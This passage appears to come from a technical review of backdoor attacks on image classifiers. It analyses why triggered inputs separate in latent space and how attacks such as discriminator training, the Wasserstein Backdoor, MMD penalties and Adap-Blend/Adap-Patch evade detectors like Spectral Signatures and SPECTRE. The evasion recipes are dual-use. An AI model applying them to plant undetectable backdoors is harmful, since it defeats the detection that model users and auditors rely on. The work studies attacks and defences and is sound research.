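A regularization sample, such as a stickered stop sign labelled "stop", both penalises a signal that outweighs everything else and breaks the rule that a sticker always means "speed limit". Qi and colleagues chose these samples for both reasons, so we can't tell from the success of an attack that uses them which explanation is correct.

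The explanations differ about what happens to the rest of the image. Under the first, the network still represents the stop sign but the trigger outweighs it, while under the second the network may not represent the stop sign at all. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, estimated the mutual information between an image's representations with and without the trigger. In networks trained with labels, strengthening the trigger quickly raised the ASR to around 100% and lowered the mutual information to its minimum. So the networks had largely stopped representing the rest of the image, which favours the shortcut explanation. But the trigger changed the image's frequencies, and a strong change of this kind can obscure the picture itself, which would also lower the mutual information.

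All-to-all attacks provide another test, because the label depends on the source class as well as the trigger. *FLARE* compared them with ordinary single-target attacks on CIFAR-10. The ASR of the single-target attacks approached 100% in the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), while the ASR of the all-to-all attacks lagged behind clean accuracy. With a patch trigger, the part of the image that most influenced the prediction was concentrated around the patch in the single-target attack, but shifted to the rest of the image in the all-to-all version. When the trigger was a warp, plots of the all-to-all attack showed no clear separation in most layers.

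This result matches the shortcut explanation, which predicts that a network separates its triggered inputs less when it has to use the ordinary features. The evidence is only suggestive because the plots did not compare triggered inputs with the clean members of one target class.

Shortcut learning is still the usual explanation for separation. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes separate clusters to it, with the attacks of Qi and colleagues as counterexamples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) offers a reason why training finds the shortcut so easily. Each training sample contributes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would reduce its loss. When poisoned samples all contain the same trigger, their gradients point in a similar direction and add up, so N poisoned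 samples push the weights about N times as hard as one.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task to be orthogonal. A small step towards learning one task therefore leaves the loss on the other unchanged, to a first approximation, as one would expect if the tasks were unrelated.

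These findings describe what ordinary training tends to produce. If the shortcut explanation is right, triggered and target-class inputs stay separated because nothing in ordinary training draws them together, and a training method that did so might produce a backdoor with much less separation.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning may be such a method. It trains a feature extractor without labels by making altered copies of an image, such as different crops, have similar representations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTRL, a poison-only attack on contrastive learning. The attacker adds a faint frequency pattern to some target-class images, at most 1% of the training set. Copies of these images contain both the pattern and the features of the class, so training associates the two. The victim then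 trains a small classifier on clean, labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 62% and 85%, depending on the contrastive method. In a two-dimensional plot, triggered test images overlapped heavily with the target class, whereas supervised training with the same trigger produced separate clusters.

The main measurement behind this claim is the share of each triggered image's 100 nearest clean images that belong to the target class. Li and colleagues found that this share reached 100% at some trigger strengths. But triggered images in a separate, tight cluster would also score 100% if the target class were the nearest clean class, so the score does not rule out separation.

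The group's 2023 study used a better test that also counted triggered images as possible neighbours. For one contrastive method on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours of clean target-class images were triggered, and about the same share were clean members of the class. Supervised attacks showed no such mixing. The test still has a weakness, because the contrastive attack makes its poisoned images from target-class images. If the test used those, it compared target-class images with and without the trigger, and some overlap is unsurprising.

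Some separation also remained. In the 2022 study, SCAn caught 28% of CTRL's triggered images, compared with 63% for a supervised attack with the same trigger, while wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean images. If all the false alarms fell on the target class, and that class made up a tenth of the clean images, SCAn would have flagged 5% of the class, and the total variation distance between triggered and clean target-class images would be at least 0.23 (0.28 minus 0.05). Images on which the trigger failed could account for part of this separation, since the attack success rate was at most about 85% in the main CIFAR-10 experiments.

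Contrastive learning doesn't always have this effect. *DSBA* (2026) reports that triggered inputs are clearly separate from clean ones under BadEncoder, an attack in which the adversary releases a backdoored feature extractor.

CTRL is evidence that a backdoor can work without a distinct cluster of triggered inputs. SCAn still detected a difference, so CTRL does not refute the weaker claim that some detectable difference always remains.

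## Can an attacker who controls training remove the separation?

An attacker who controls training can remove most of the measurable separation between triggered and clean target-class inputs, and the backdoor still works almost every time. When Xia and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, average ASR fell from 99.3% to 99.2% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 90.2%. Some difference between the triggered and clean inputs remained. Two earlier attacks could not fully reach their goal because their penalties compared triggered inputs with clean inputs of every class.

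### Training against a discriminator

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri trained two networks against each other. The first is the classifier with the backdoor. The second, a discriminator with three layers, receives a latent representation and predicts whether the input carried the trigger. If L is the classifier's usual loss on clean and poisoned images, and L_D is the discriminator's loss, then:

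- the discriminator minimises L_D
- the classifier minimises L − λ·L_D

The minus sign rewards the classifier for representations that the discriminator misclassifies. The constant λ, between 10 and 50 in the experiments, sets the size of that reward.

Tan and Shokri began with ordinary backdoored networks, trained on data in which 5% of the images had a white square added. They then continued training with the discriminator and ran two of the detectors described earlier. For Activation Clustering, they report the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely the two clusters match the true division into poisoned and clean images. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random split.

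| Network and dataset | Poisoned images left by Spectral Signatures | Left by random deletion | Rand index, ordinary backdoor | Rand index, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 53.5% | 0.979 | 0.182 |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 68.5% | 31% | 0.997 | 0.271 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 53.5% | 0.998 | 0.0006 |
| VGG, GTSRB | 54.4% | 31% | 0.997 | 0.642 |

With the ordinary backdoors, Spectral Signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in place. The table includes a column for random deletion because the method always deletes a fixed number of images, here 1.5 times as many as were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images made up 31% of the target class, so the method deleted 46.5% of the class. Deleting that many at random would have left 53.5% of the poisoned images. On GTSRB, the poisoned share was 46%, so random deletion would have left only 31% of them.

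On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures therefore did about as well as chance. On GTSRB it did much worse than chance, which is evidence of separation. With VGG, it deleted 69% of the class but only 45.6% of the poisoned images, so it deleted about 89% of the clean ones. The outlier score still distinguished the two groups, but clean images had the higher scores. The total variation distance between the groups was therefore at least about 0.4. The same calculation for DenseNet on GTSRB gives a lower bound of about two thirds.

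Clustering also gave uneven results, failing completely for VGG on CIFAR-10 but still finding much of the division for VGG on GTSRB. The attacker's best result came from the only network trained against the discriminator for 1,000 epochs, while the others were trained for 30. Longer training might have helped the others, although the settings also differed in other ways.

Tan and Shokri also retrained networks on the images that each detector did not remove, and the new networks had ASRs between 74% and 97%. This is weak evidence that the representations overlapped, because a few hundred remaining poisoned images can be enough to create a backdoor. Tran and colleagues needed only 250 for an ASR close to 90%, and Spectral Signatures left at least 1,004 each time.

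A narrower attack in the same paper hides a difference from one defence without removing it. The defence disables the neurons whose average activation differs most between triggered and clean inputs. For DenseNet on GTSRB, the attacker retrained the network to shrink the activations of its backdoor neurons by a factor of 100,000. The defence then disabled ordinary neurons first, and the backdoor survived. But multiplying an activation by a constant loses no information, so exact rescaling leaves the total variation distance unchanged.

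### Learning the trigger as well

In the Wasserstein Backdoor, which Doan, Lao and Li (2021) introduced in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, the attacker learns the trigger along with the classifier. A generator network g produces a faint pattern for each image, so that T(x) = x + g(x), and a limit of 0.01 on the change to any pixel keeps the pattern invisible. The two networks have different objectives:

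- the classifier minimises its loss on clean images and on triggered images
- the generator minimises the classifier's loss on triggered images, plus a distance R between the latent representations of clean and triggered images

Only the generator is trained with a latent penalty, which pushes it to produce patterns that move images close to clean ones in the classifier's latent space. On the larger datasets, the attacker alternates between training the two networks for 50 epochs, then freezes the generator and trains the classifier alone for another 450.

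R is a version of the sliced Wasserstein distance described earlier. Doan and colleagues replaced the usual random lines with the weight vectors of the output layer, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten lines. Their proof that R is zero only when the two distributions are identical must be wrong, because the representations have 512 entries and a group can shift at right angles to all ten lines without changing any projection. An attacker could therefore bring R to zero and still leave a large separation.

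Evidence that the attack reduces separation has to come from other measurements, such as clustering. In the four settings that Tan and Shokri had used, the adjusted Rand index was between 0.0002 and 0.10, and the ASR was at least 99.7%. Doan and colleagues compare these ASRs with 74% to 96% for the discriminator attack, but the comparison is unfair because Tan and Shokri measured the lower figures after a defender had filtered the data and retrained the network.

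Doan and colleagues also tested all-to-all attacks, which move each class to the next one.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-one | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| GTSRB | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 57% | 99% | 58% | 58% |

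In an all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise an image's true class to move the image to the next class. On TinyImageNet it could recognise the true class of only 58% of clean images, so the low all-to-all ASR doesn't mean that the trigger failed.

The supplement reports normalised Wasserstein distances between triggered and clean images that the model assigns to the same class, which is the relevant comparison for latent separation. The example of an attack without a latent penalty is WaNet, which slightly warps the image.

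| Dataset and attack | Two clean samples | WaNet | Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-one | 0.010 | 0.351 | 0.045 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 0.006 | 0.718 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 0.027 | 0.253 | 0.084 |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 0.027 | 0.471 | 0.125 |

In every case, Doan and colleagues' attack reduced the latent distance between backdoored and clean target-class samples by at least two thirds compared with WaNet. The remaining distance was still three to five times the distance between two clean samples, and the reported variation between measurements is too small to explain the difference.

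### Why the choice of clean inputs matters

As written, both penalties compare triggered inputs with the clean inputs of all classes. The earlier bound implies that these groups cannot match in a working all-to-one attack, so neither penalty can reach zero, and each penalty's effect on triggered inputs depends on how it measures distance.

An attacker who trains the classifier against a discriminator can't reduce the discriminator to chance, but this training still favors removing the separation between triggered and clean target-class inputs. Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, the clean inputs are split evenly among ten classes that don't overlap in latent space, and the backdoor always works. The target region then contains all the triggered inputs and a tenth of the clean ones, so the best discriminator is on average about 91% confident that an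 input there is triggered. The classifier can't lower this average without weakening the backdoor, but it can stop the discriminator from distinguishing inputs within the region by giving triggered inputs the same distribution as clean target-class inputs.

A Wasserstein penalty has a different optimum because it depends on how far one group would have to move to match the other. In the earlier two-dimensional example, half the clean inputs are target-class inputs at (4,0) and half are source-class inputs at (0,4). If every triggered input is at (4,0), half of them would have to move to (0,4), and the Wasserstein-2 distance (the square root of the average squared movement) is 4. If half the triggered inputs move to just on the target's side of the boundary, near (2,2), the distance falls to about 2. The model still assigns all the triggered inputs to the target class, but half are now about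 2.8 away from the clean target-class inputs.

So this penalty can pull some triggered inputs towards the other classes. The classification loss limits this effect because it favours confident predictions. The measured distances show that triggered inputs ended up near the target class, but the pull may explain some of the remaining gap.

The conflict disappears in a balanced all-to-all attack because the two pools can match. If they match exactly, the groups within each predicted class match too. In practice, the Wasserstein Backdoor's remaining distance was smaller for the all-to-all attack on MNIST but larger on CIFAR-10.

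### Matching the target class

Xia and colleagues avoided the conflict in all-to-one attacks by comparing triggered images only with clean images of the target class. Their loss is the sum of:

- the usual loss on clean images
- the usual loss on triggered images
- λ times the squared MMD between triggered and clean target-class images, averaged over three depths of the network

This penalty can reach zero without weakening the backdoor, because clean target-class images are already in the target region. The network recomputes the penalty for each batch of training images. Each estimate is noisy because, on CIFAR-10, a batch of 256 contains only about 23 triggered images and 23 clean target-class images.

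With λ = 0.3, the penalty had almost no effect on the backdoor, as the ASR and accuracy figures above show, but it greatly weakened the detectors. To test Activation Clustering, Xia and colleagues used 500 images, half of them triggered, and calculated the F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are triggered with the share of triggered images that the detector flags. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average F1 across attacks fell as follows:

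| Depth | Ordinary backdoor | With MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.986 | 0.598 |
| Middle | 0.997 | 0.546 |
| Deepest | 0.979 | 0.645 |

On an equal mixture of clean and backdoored images, flagging images by coin flip gives an F1 of 0.5, and flagging every image gives 0.67. The clustering scores, which fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 on CelebA, are all between these two values, so they provide no evidence that the detector found anything useful.

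Spectral Signatures gave similar results. So did a third detector, which learns the directions in which 200 clean representations vary and flags inputs that those directions describe poorly. Xia and colleagues chose the threshold that gave this detector its highest F1. Flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the inputs are backdoored, so the detector's score could not fall below that, however well the attack worked.

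Versions of MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which compare whole distributions, hid the backdoor better than a linear version, which compares only the averages of the two groups. But even the linear version greatly reduced detection.

### How much difference remained

The relative ordering score introduced earlier shows that triggered inputs still differed from clean ones. A score of 3 puts them beyond the nearest other class, and 2 puts them between that class and a second clean sample. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

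| Where the penalty applied | Shallowest | Middle | Deepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.79 | 2.85 | 2.50 |
| Deepest layer only | 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| All three layers | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With the penalty at all three layers, triggered inputs were almost always closer to clean target-class samples than the nearest other class was, but not as close as a second clean sample. A score of 2 covers a wide range, because the distance to the nearest other class can be more than a hundred times the distance between two clean samples, as in the earlier PreActResNet-18 example. The clustering results are better evidence that the remaining difference was small.

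Some difference was also unavoidable because the ASR was higher than the model's clean accuracy. If accuracy on the target class was close to the 90.2% average, the total variation distance between triggered test images and all genuine target-class test images was at least 0.09, by the earlier bound. To remove this difference, the attacker would have to accept an ASR of about 90%.

The Wasserstein Backdoor on TinyImageNet is a more extreme case. With an ASR of 99% and average clean accuracy of 57%, the distance would be at least 0.42. But both papers excluded misclassified target-class images when measuring separation, and without those images the minimum distance is close to zero.

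### Constraining only the last layer

When Xia and colleagues applied the penalty only at the deepest layer, the score there fell to 2.00, as it did with the full penalty. The score fell only partway at the middle layer, to 2.25, and rose slightly at the shallowest. Detectors could still use the shallow representations. With PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering reached an F1 of 0.96 on these representations and Spectral Signatures reached 0.99, and some scores were higher than without any penalty.

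A network can satisfy a penalty at the last layer without changing how its early layers respond to the trigger, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality. A defender who has the whole network can then look for the separation at an earlier layer.

The deeper penalties can still be necessary despite the inequality. The penalty at the shallowest layer leaves a small difference, and MMD, unlike total variation distance, can grow from layer to layer.

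Xia and colleagues concluded that constraining only the last hidden layer, as earlier attacks such as the discriminator attack and the Wasserstein Backdoor do, is not enough to evade detection. Their experiment supports this for their own MMD penalty, but the Wasserstein Backdoor applies its penalty to the trigger instead of the classifier, so the classifier's early layers could behave differently.

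### Penalties with other targets

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, also compared triggered images with the target class, but penalized only the squared distance between each triggered representation and the mean of the clean target-class representations. The attack success rate was 99.87% on GTSRB and 99.96% on CelebA, and clean accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

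This penalty is smallest when every triggered input lands exactly on the mean. Genuine members of the class are scattered around it, so triggered inputs could stand out by being too tightly packed. Zhong and colleagues didn't test clustering, but they did test a defence that disables neurons inactive on clean images. Without the penalty, disabling 504 neurons cut the ASR to about 23% and lowered clean accuracy by only about three percentage points. With the penalty, ASR and clean accuracy fell together, so the backdoor and the ordinary task apparently relied on many of the same neurons.

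*DEFEAT*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, compared each triggered image with its own clean version. It attached small classifiers to several late layers and penalised differences between their outputs for the two versions. In the traffic-sign example, this penalty pulls a stickered stop sign towards clean stop signs, so it could increase the separation from speed-limit signs. The penalty also conflicts with the backdoor, which needs stickered and clean stop signs to have different representations. The ASR was at least 98.76%, so the representations must still have differed.

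Some attackers can change only part of the network. In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed only the output layer of a clean network, about 5,000 of its 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They enlarged the target region to include points between the target class and the other classes, then altered each image slightly to move its representation near one of those points. The ASR was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on TinyImageNet, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.48 and 0.40. They acknowledge that the discriminator attack and the Wasserstein Backdoor are better hidden in latent space.

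This attack does not change the feature extractor, so matching the target class more closely requires larger changes to the image. When Zhang and colleagues tried to match genuine target-class representations directly on CIFAR-10, the average size of the change rose from 1.28 to 2.90. An attacker who can train the feature extractor can avoid this trade-off by changing how the network represents the trigger.

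### Signs of a backdoor elsewhere

A backdoor can still be detectable after latent separation is removed. Xia and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to a given class. A class that needs an unusually small patch is probably the target of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct patch triggers after training with the MMD penalty, because it relies on the model's output and doesn't need the triggered inputs to form a cluster.

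A backdoor can also leave signs in the network's weights. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes the network. They also found that adding the trigger to an image changed the outputs of a few neurons much more than those of the rest. This measurement compares an image with its own triggered version, so even a backdoor with no latent separation from the target class could have such neurons.

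The study's 12 attacks didn't include the discriminator attack, the Wasserstein Backdoor or the MMD attack, so it doesn't replicate their results on latent separation. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also built their own attack, Grond, which replaces the weights of the most sensitive neurons with the layer's average after every epoch. With 5% of the training set poisoned, its ASR was 98% without a defence and at least 80% after each of nine pruning and fine-tuning defences. They describe reduced latent separation as a by-product, since Grond doesn't penalise separation, but they support this only with plots.

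### An attempt with data alone

Xia and colleagues also tried to get the same effect without controlling the victim's training. Using a clean network, they optimised a trigger to make the network assign images to the target class and to make the images' representations resemble those of clean images. They then poisoned a dataset with this trigger and trained a new network on it in the ordinary way.

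The new network learned the backdoor, but the difference between triggered and clean inputs was more visible. The trigger had matched the target class in the first network's latent space, and the second network's loss did not encourage it to preserve that match. Xia and colleagues call the attempt preliminary and give no measurements, but they still expect that poisoned data alone can reduce the difference.

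The Wasserstein Backdoor shows that ordinary training does not always restore a large separation. Its classifier trained for hundreds of epochs with a fixed trigger and no latent penalty in its loss, and the final separation was still small. But the classifier and trigger had adapted to each other before this training, whereas a poison-only attacker has to choose the trigger before the victim's network exists.

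## Can poisoned data alone remove the separation, and at what cost?

Poisoned data alone can remove much of the separation, but existing attacks leave some of it in place and usually have a lower attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues brought poisoned and clean training images much closer together in latent space without controlling the victim's training. This lowered the ASR by 12.5 percentage points for one kind of trigger and by about one point for another. The drop comes mostly from training examples that weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, not from the poisoned images' resemblance to the target class.

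### A trigger that works on only one class

Tang and colleagues first tested how much an ordinary backdoor depends on the rest of the image. They poisoned GTSRB with 200 triggered images, all from one traffic-sign class. The trained network assigned to the target class 55% of triggered images from all classes and at least 98.7% of triggered images that belonged to no traffic-sign class. The trigger was therefore usually enough by itself.

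The TaCT attack adds triggered images from other classes to the training data with their correct labels. For example, the network learns to classify a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" but a yield sign with a sticker as "yield", so it has to use both the sticker and the sign. When poisoned images made up 2% of the training data and correctly labelled triggered images made up 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of source-class images and 12.1% of images from other classes. Raising the share of correctly labelled triggered images to 1% changed these figures to 98.0% and 4.7%.

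The TaCT attack hid the poisoned class from Activation Clustering. When set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, Activation Clustering also flagged 77.5% of clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with none for ordinary backdoors. At the same detection rate against TaCT, SCAn flagged only 0.15% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10.

Qi and colleagues later found a clear separation under TaCT when they trained with standard random flips and crops. SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample, even when there were only 50.

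A likely reason is that the class of a triggered image always determines its label in TaCT, so the network can learn "stop sign with a sticker" as a separate category. The network then uses stop-sign features for these images, but nothing makes their latent representations resemble those of speed-limit signs.

### Labels that the image does not explain

Qi and colleagues removed that rule. They added the trigger to images from all classes and chose at random which ones to relabel. For a triggered image with true class y:

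- its label is the target class t with probability 1 − η
- its label stays y with probability η

The images that keep their labels are the regularization samples. Two stop signs with stickers can now have different labels, so to fit both the poisoned and the regularization samples, the network has to combine the trigger with details of the individual image. Qi and colleagues expected this to produce representations that mix the two.

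The same samples also weaken the backdoor. A network can memorise the labels of its training images, but for a new triggered image the best estimate of the target's probability is 1 − η. Qi and colleagues used η = 1/2 for one attack and 2/3 for the other. If the test-time trigger were the same as in training, the target class would be as likely as the true class in the first attack and less likely in the second.

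They therefore used a weaker trigger in training than at test time. The regularization samples train the network to resist the weak trigger, but the full trigger can still activate the backdoor. They also varied the trigger across training images so that the poisoned samples would scatter in latent space instead of forming a tight cluster.

In Adap-Blend, the trigger is a picture laid faintly over the whole image. The attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image at 15% opacity. At test time, they use the whole picture at 20% opacity. In Adap-Patch, each training image gets one of four small patches at 20% to 50% opacity. Test images get two patches at full opacity.

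### Results on CIFAR-10

Each attack used 150 poisoned samples. Adap-Blend added 150 regularization samples and Adap-Patch added 300. The table compares each attack with a version that has no regularization samples, which is the ordinary Blend attack for Adap-Blend and an attack with the same patches for Adap-Patch. The last four columns give the share of poisoned samples that each detector removed.

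| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 89.0% | 0.261 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0.107 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Same patches, no regularization | 100% | not given | 62.7% | 0% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.086 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was at least 91.5% in every case, compared with 92.0% for a network trained without poison. In the runs comparing the two patch attacks directly, Adap-Patch had an ASR of 98.8%, so hiding reduced it by only about one point.

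Some of the zeros are weak evidence. Activation Clustering also missed both ordinary attacks, and SCAn missed ordinary Blend, so their failure on Adap-Blend doesn't show that it reduced the separation. Both detectors need more poisoned samples. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number for ordinary Blend to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85% of them and SCAn 95%.

SPECTRE is more informative because it caught nearly all the poisoned samples from both ordinary attacks. But it deletes images only from the class it scores as most suspicious. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class would have removed about 4% of the poisoned ones, so a rate of 0% over three runs suggests that SPECTRE chose the wrong class. Its failure shows that the target class no longer stood out from the other classes, but not how well the poisoned samples blended in within that class.

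The drop in the silhouette score is better evidence for that. At a score of 0.107, an image's average distance to its own group is about nine tenths of its average distance to the other group, compared with about three quarters for ordinary Blend.

### Training images and test images

These silhouette scores describe training images, which carry the weaker trigger. The backdoor has to work on test images with the full trigger, and those could be further from the target class.

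A detector called STRIP provides some evidence that this matters for Adap-Patch. STRIP lays clean images over an input and flags the input if the network's prediction barely changes. In tests by Qi and colleagues, where STRIP wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images, it caught 21% of Adap-Patch's poisoned training images but 99.9% of its triggered test images. The full trigger apparently dominated the prediction much as an ordinary trigger does. By contrast, STRIP caught only 0.7% of Adap-Blend's poisoned training images and 7.4% of its triggered test images. STRIP examines outputs, so it doesn't measure latent separation directly.

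An attacker can weaken the test trigger to avoid STRIP, but the ASR then falls:

| Adap-Patch trigger at test time | ASR | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Two patches at full opacity | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| First pair at 50% and 70% opacity | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| One patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

### How much ASR the attacks give up

Qi and colleagues kept 150 poisoned samples in Adap-Blend and varied the number of regularization samples.

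| Regularization samples | ASR | Poisoned samples SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Up to about 200 samples, the attack success rate (ASR) falls but concealment improves. Beyond that, the ASR falls by another 17.6 points and the attack gets no better at evading SPECTRE.

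How much ASR an attacker must give up for a given amount of concealment also depends on the design of the trigger. With 150 regularization samples but the same full trigger in training and at test time, the ASR was only 52.1%, and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the poisoned samples. The weaker and more varied training triggers raised the ASR to 76.5% and reduced the share of poisoned samples removed to 6.9%.

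A weak backdoor can still be detected. Ordinary Blend with 50 poisoned samples had a lower ASR (69.7%) than Adap-Blend, but SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned samples.

The number of poisoned samples limits Adap-Blend from both sides. With few of them, the regularization samples overwhelm the backdoor:

| Poisoned samples | ASR, Blend | ASR, Adap-Blend | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% | 18.1% | 51.6 |
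| 100 | 81.4% | 58.2% | 23.2 |
| 150 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 12.5 |

The separation returns when there are many poisoned samples. When Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned samples and increased the number of regularization samples in proportion, the detectors became much more effective against both attacks. Their explanation is that a pattern repeated so often becomes statistically prominent, and the network learns a strong response to it despite the regularization.

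### Other datasets and networks

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks on GTSRB and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Blend | Adap-Blend | Ordinary patch attack | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 86.4% | 82.2% | 99.5% | 63.1% |
| Imagenette | 93.1% | 60.8% | 98.3% | 85.7% |

The losses range from 4 to 36 points, and neither attack consistently loses less. The patch comparisons are less exact than the one on CIFAR-10, because the ordinary attacks did not use the same set of patches as Adap-Patch.

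On Imagenette, SPECTRE removed every poisoned sample from the ordinary attacks and none from the adaptive ones. On GTSRB, SPECTRE missed even the ordinary Blend attack, while Spectral Signatures removed 43% of the poisoned samples from Adap-Blend and 74% from Adap-Patch. However, Spectral Signatures also discarded about 18% and 25% of all clean images, respectively.

Changing the network on CIFAR-10 had a larger effect on concealment. With MobileNet-V2, Spectral Signatures removed about 3% of the poisoned samples from each attack, no better than random deletion. With VGG-16, it removed 59% of Adap-Blend's poisoned samples and 53% of Adap-Patch's, while deleting only about 3% of the clean images in the target class. The total variation distance between poisoned and clean target-class images in VGG-16's latent space was therefore at least about 0.5. Adap-Patch's attack success rate was also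 lower with VGG-16, at 63.6% compared with 96.4% for MobileNet-V2.

One successful detector is enough to show that the groups differ, even though most of the detectors failed completely on these networks, as Qi and colleagues emphasise. A poison-only attacker also can't choose the victim's network, and a recipe that hides the poisoned samples in one network can leave them detectable in another.

### The difference that remained

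Some difference between poisoned and clean samples remained even in the network where the attacks worked best. Qi and colleagues trained a support vector machine on samples correctly labeled as poisoned or clean to find the best flat boundary between the two groups, then plotted each sample's distance from that boundary. The groups were much closer together than under ordinary attacks, but their distributions still differed.

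Qi and colleagues give no error rate on held-out samples, so the plot may exaggerate the difference. Spectral Signatures provides a check because it doesn't use the labels that were used to fit the boundary. Deleting images from the target class at random would remove about 4.4% of the poisoned ones, but the detector removed 13.3% of Adap-Blend's and 10.0% of Adap-Patch's. The total variation distance is therefore at least about 0.09 for Adap-Blend and 0.06 for Adap-Patch, and could be much higher.

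Triggered test images on which the backdoor fails also add to the separation, because the network assigns them to other classes and they therefore don't lie among the clean target-class images in latent space. If accuracy on the target class is close to the average of 91.6%, an ASR of 76.5% implies a distance of at least 0.15 for test images, and the ASR of 56.5% with 450 regularization samples implies at least 0.35. Adding regularization samples can therefore hide the poisoned training images better while leaving more triggered test images outside the target class.

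Qi and colleagues left open whether poisoned data alone can ever make the two groups completely indistinguishable.

### Why the ASR falls

The earlier bound implies that reducing latent separation doesn't itself lower the ASR, and Xia and colleagues' penalty lowered the average ASR by only 0.1 points. The drop in ASR in Qi and colleagues' attacks must therefore come from the method they use to reduce separation.

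Regularization samples probably lower the ASR because they carry the trigger but keep their true labels, which contradicts the backdoor. In a test of Adap-Blend that used the same trigger in training and at test time, half of the triggered training images had the target label and half had their true label. The ASR was 52.1%, close to the 50% expected if the network had learned to assign triggered images to the target class half the time. Adding regularization samples to another attack, which spreads its trigger over several separate pixels, lowered that attack's ASR from 87.7% to 73.8%.

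*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) suppressed a backdoor by adding five triggered images with correct labels and slight random noise for each poisoned image. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of a patch trigger fell from 100% to 17.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at 83%. The attacker later restores the high ASR by asking the model's owner to delete the influence of the correctly labelled images, as privacy laws may allow. *ReVeil* wasn't designed to reduce latent separation, but its result shows how much correctly labelled triggered images can lower ASR.

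TaCT also includes triggered images with correct labels, yet its ASR stays high. The difference is that a triggered image's class determines its label. Qi and colleagues tested this almost directly by giving TaCT the four patches from Adap-Patch and the same ratio of two regularization samples per poisoned sample.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | ASR | Poisoned samples SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|---|
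| TaCT with four patches | 50 | 95.4% | 90.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 50 | 75.1% | 6.0% |
| TaCT with four patches | 150 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | 97.5% | 0% |

TaCT's ASR counts only images from its source class, so the two attacks have slightly different tasks. Even so, the comparison suggests that correct labels on triggered images barely weaken the backdoor when the network can predict them, but also do little to hide the attack. Labels that the network can't predict hide the attack much better, but they weaken the backdoor.

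A strong test trigger can make up for most of the ASR lost to regularization samples. Adap-Patch has twice as many regularization samples per poisoned sample as Adap-Blend, but it lost much less ASR on CIFAR-10. Its test trigger is much stronger than its training trigger, with two opaque patches instead of one faint one.

### Choosing images near the boundary

Lost ASR can have causes other than contradictory labels. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), He, Xing and colleagues kept the trigger and labels of existing attacks and changed only which images to poison. They trained their own network on clean data and selected images for which its probabilities for the true class and the target class were within 0.2 of each other. These images are already close to the boundary between the two classes.

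They had noticed that in ordinary attacks, the closer an image was to the centre of its own class in a clean network, the further it ended up from the centre of the target class after poisoning. Images near the boundary should therefore end up closer to the target class, and plots of the latent space supported this.

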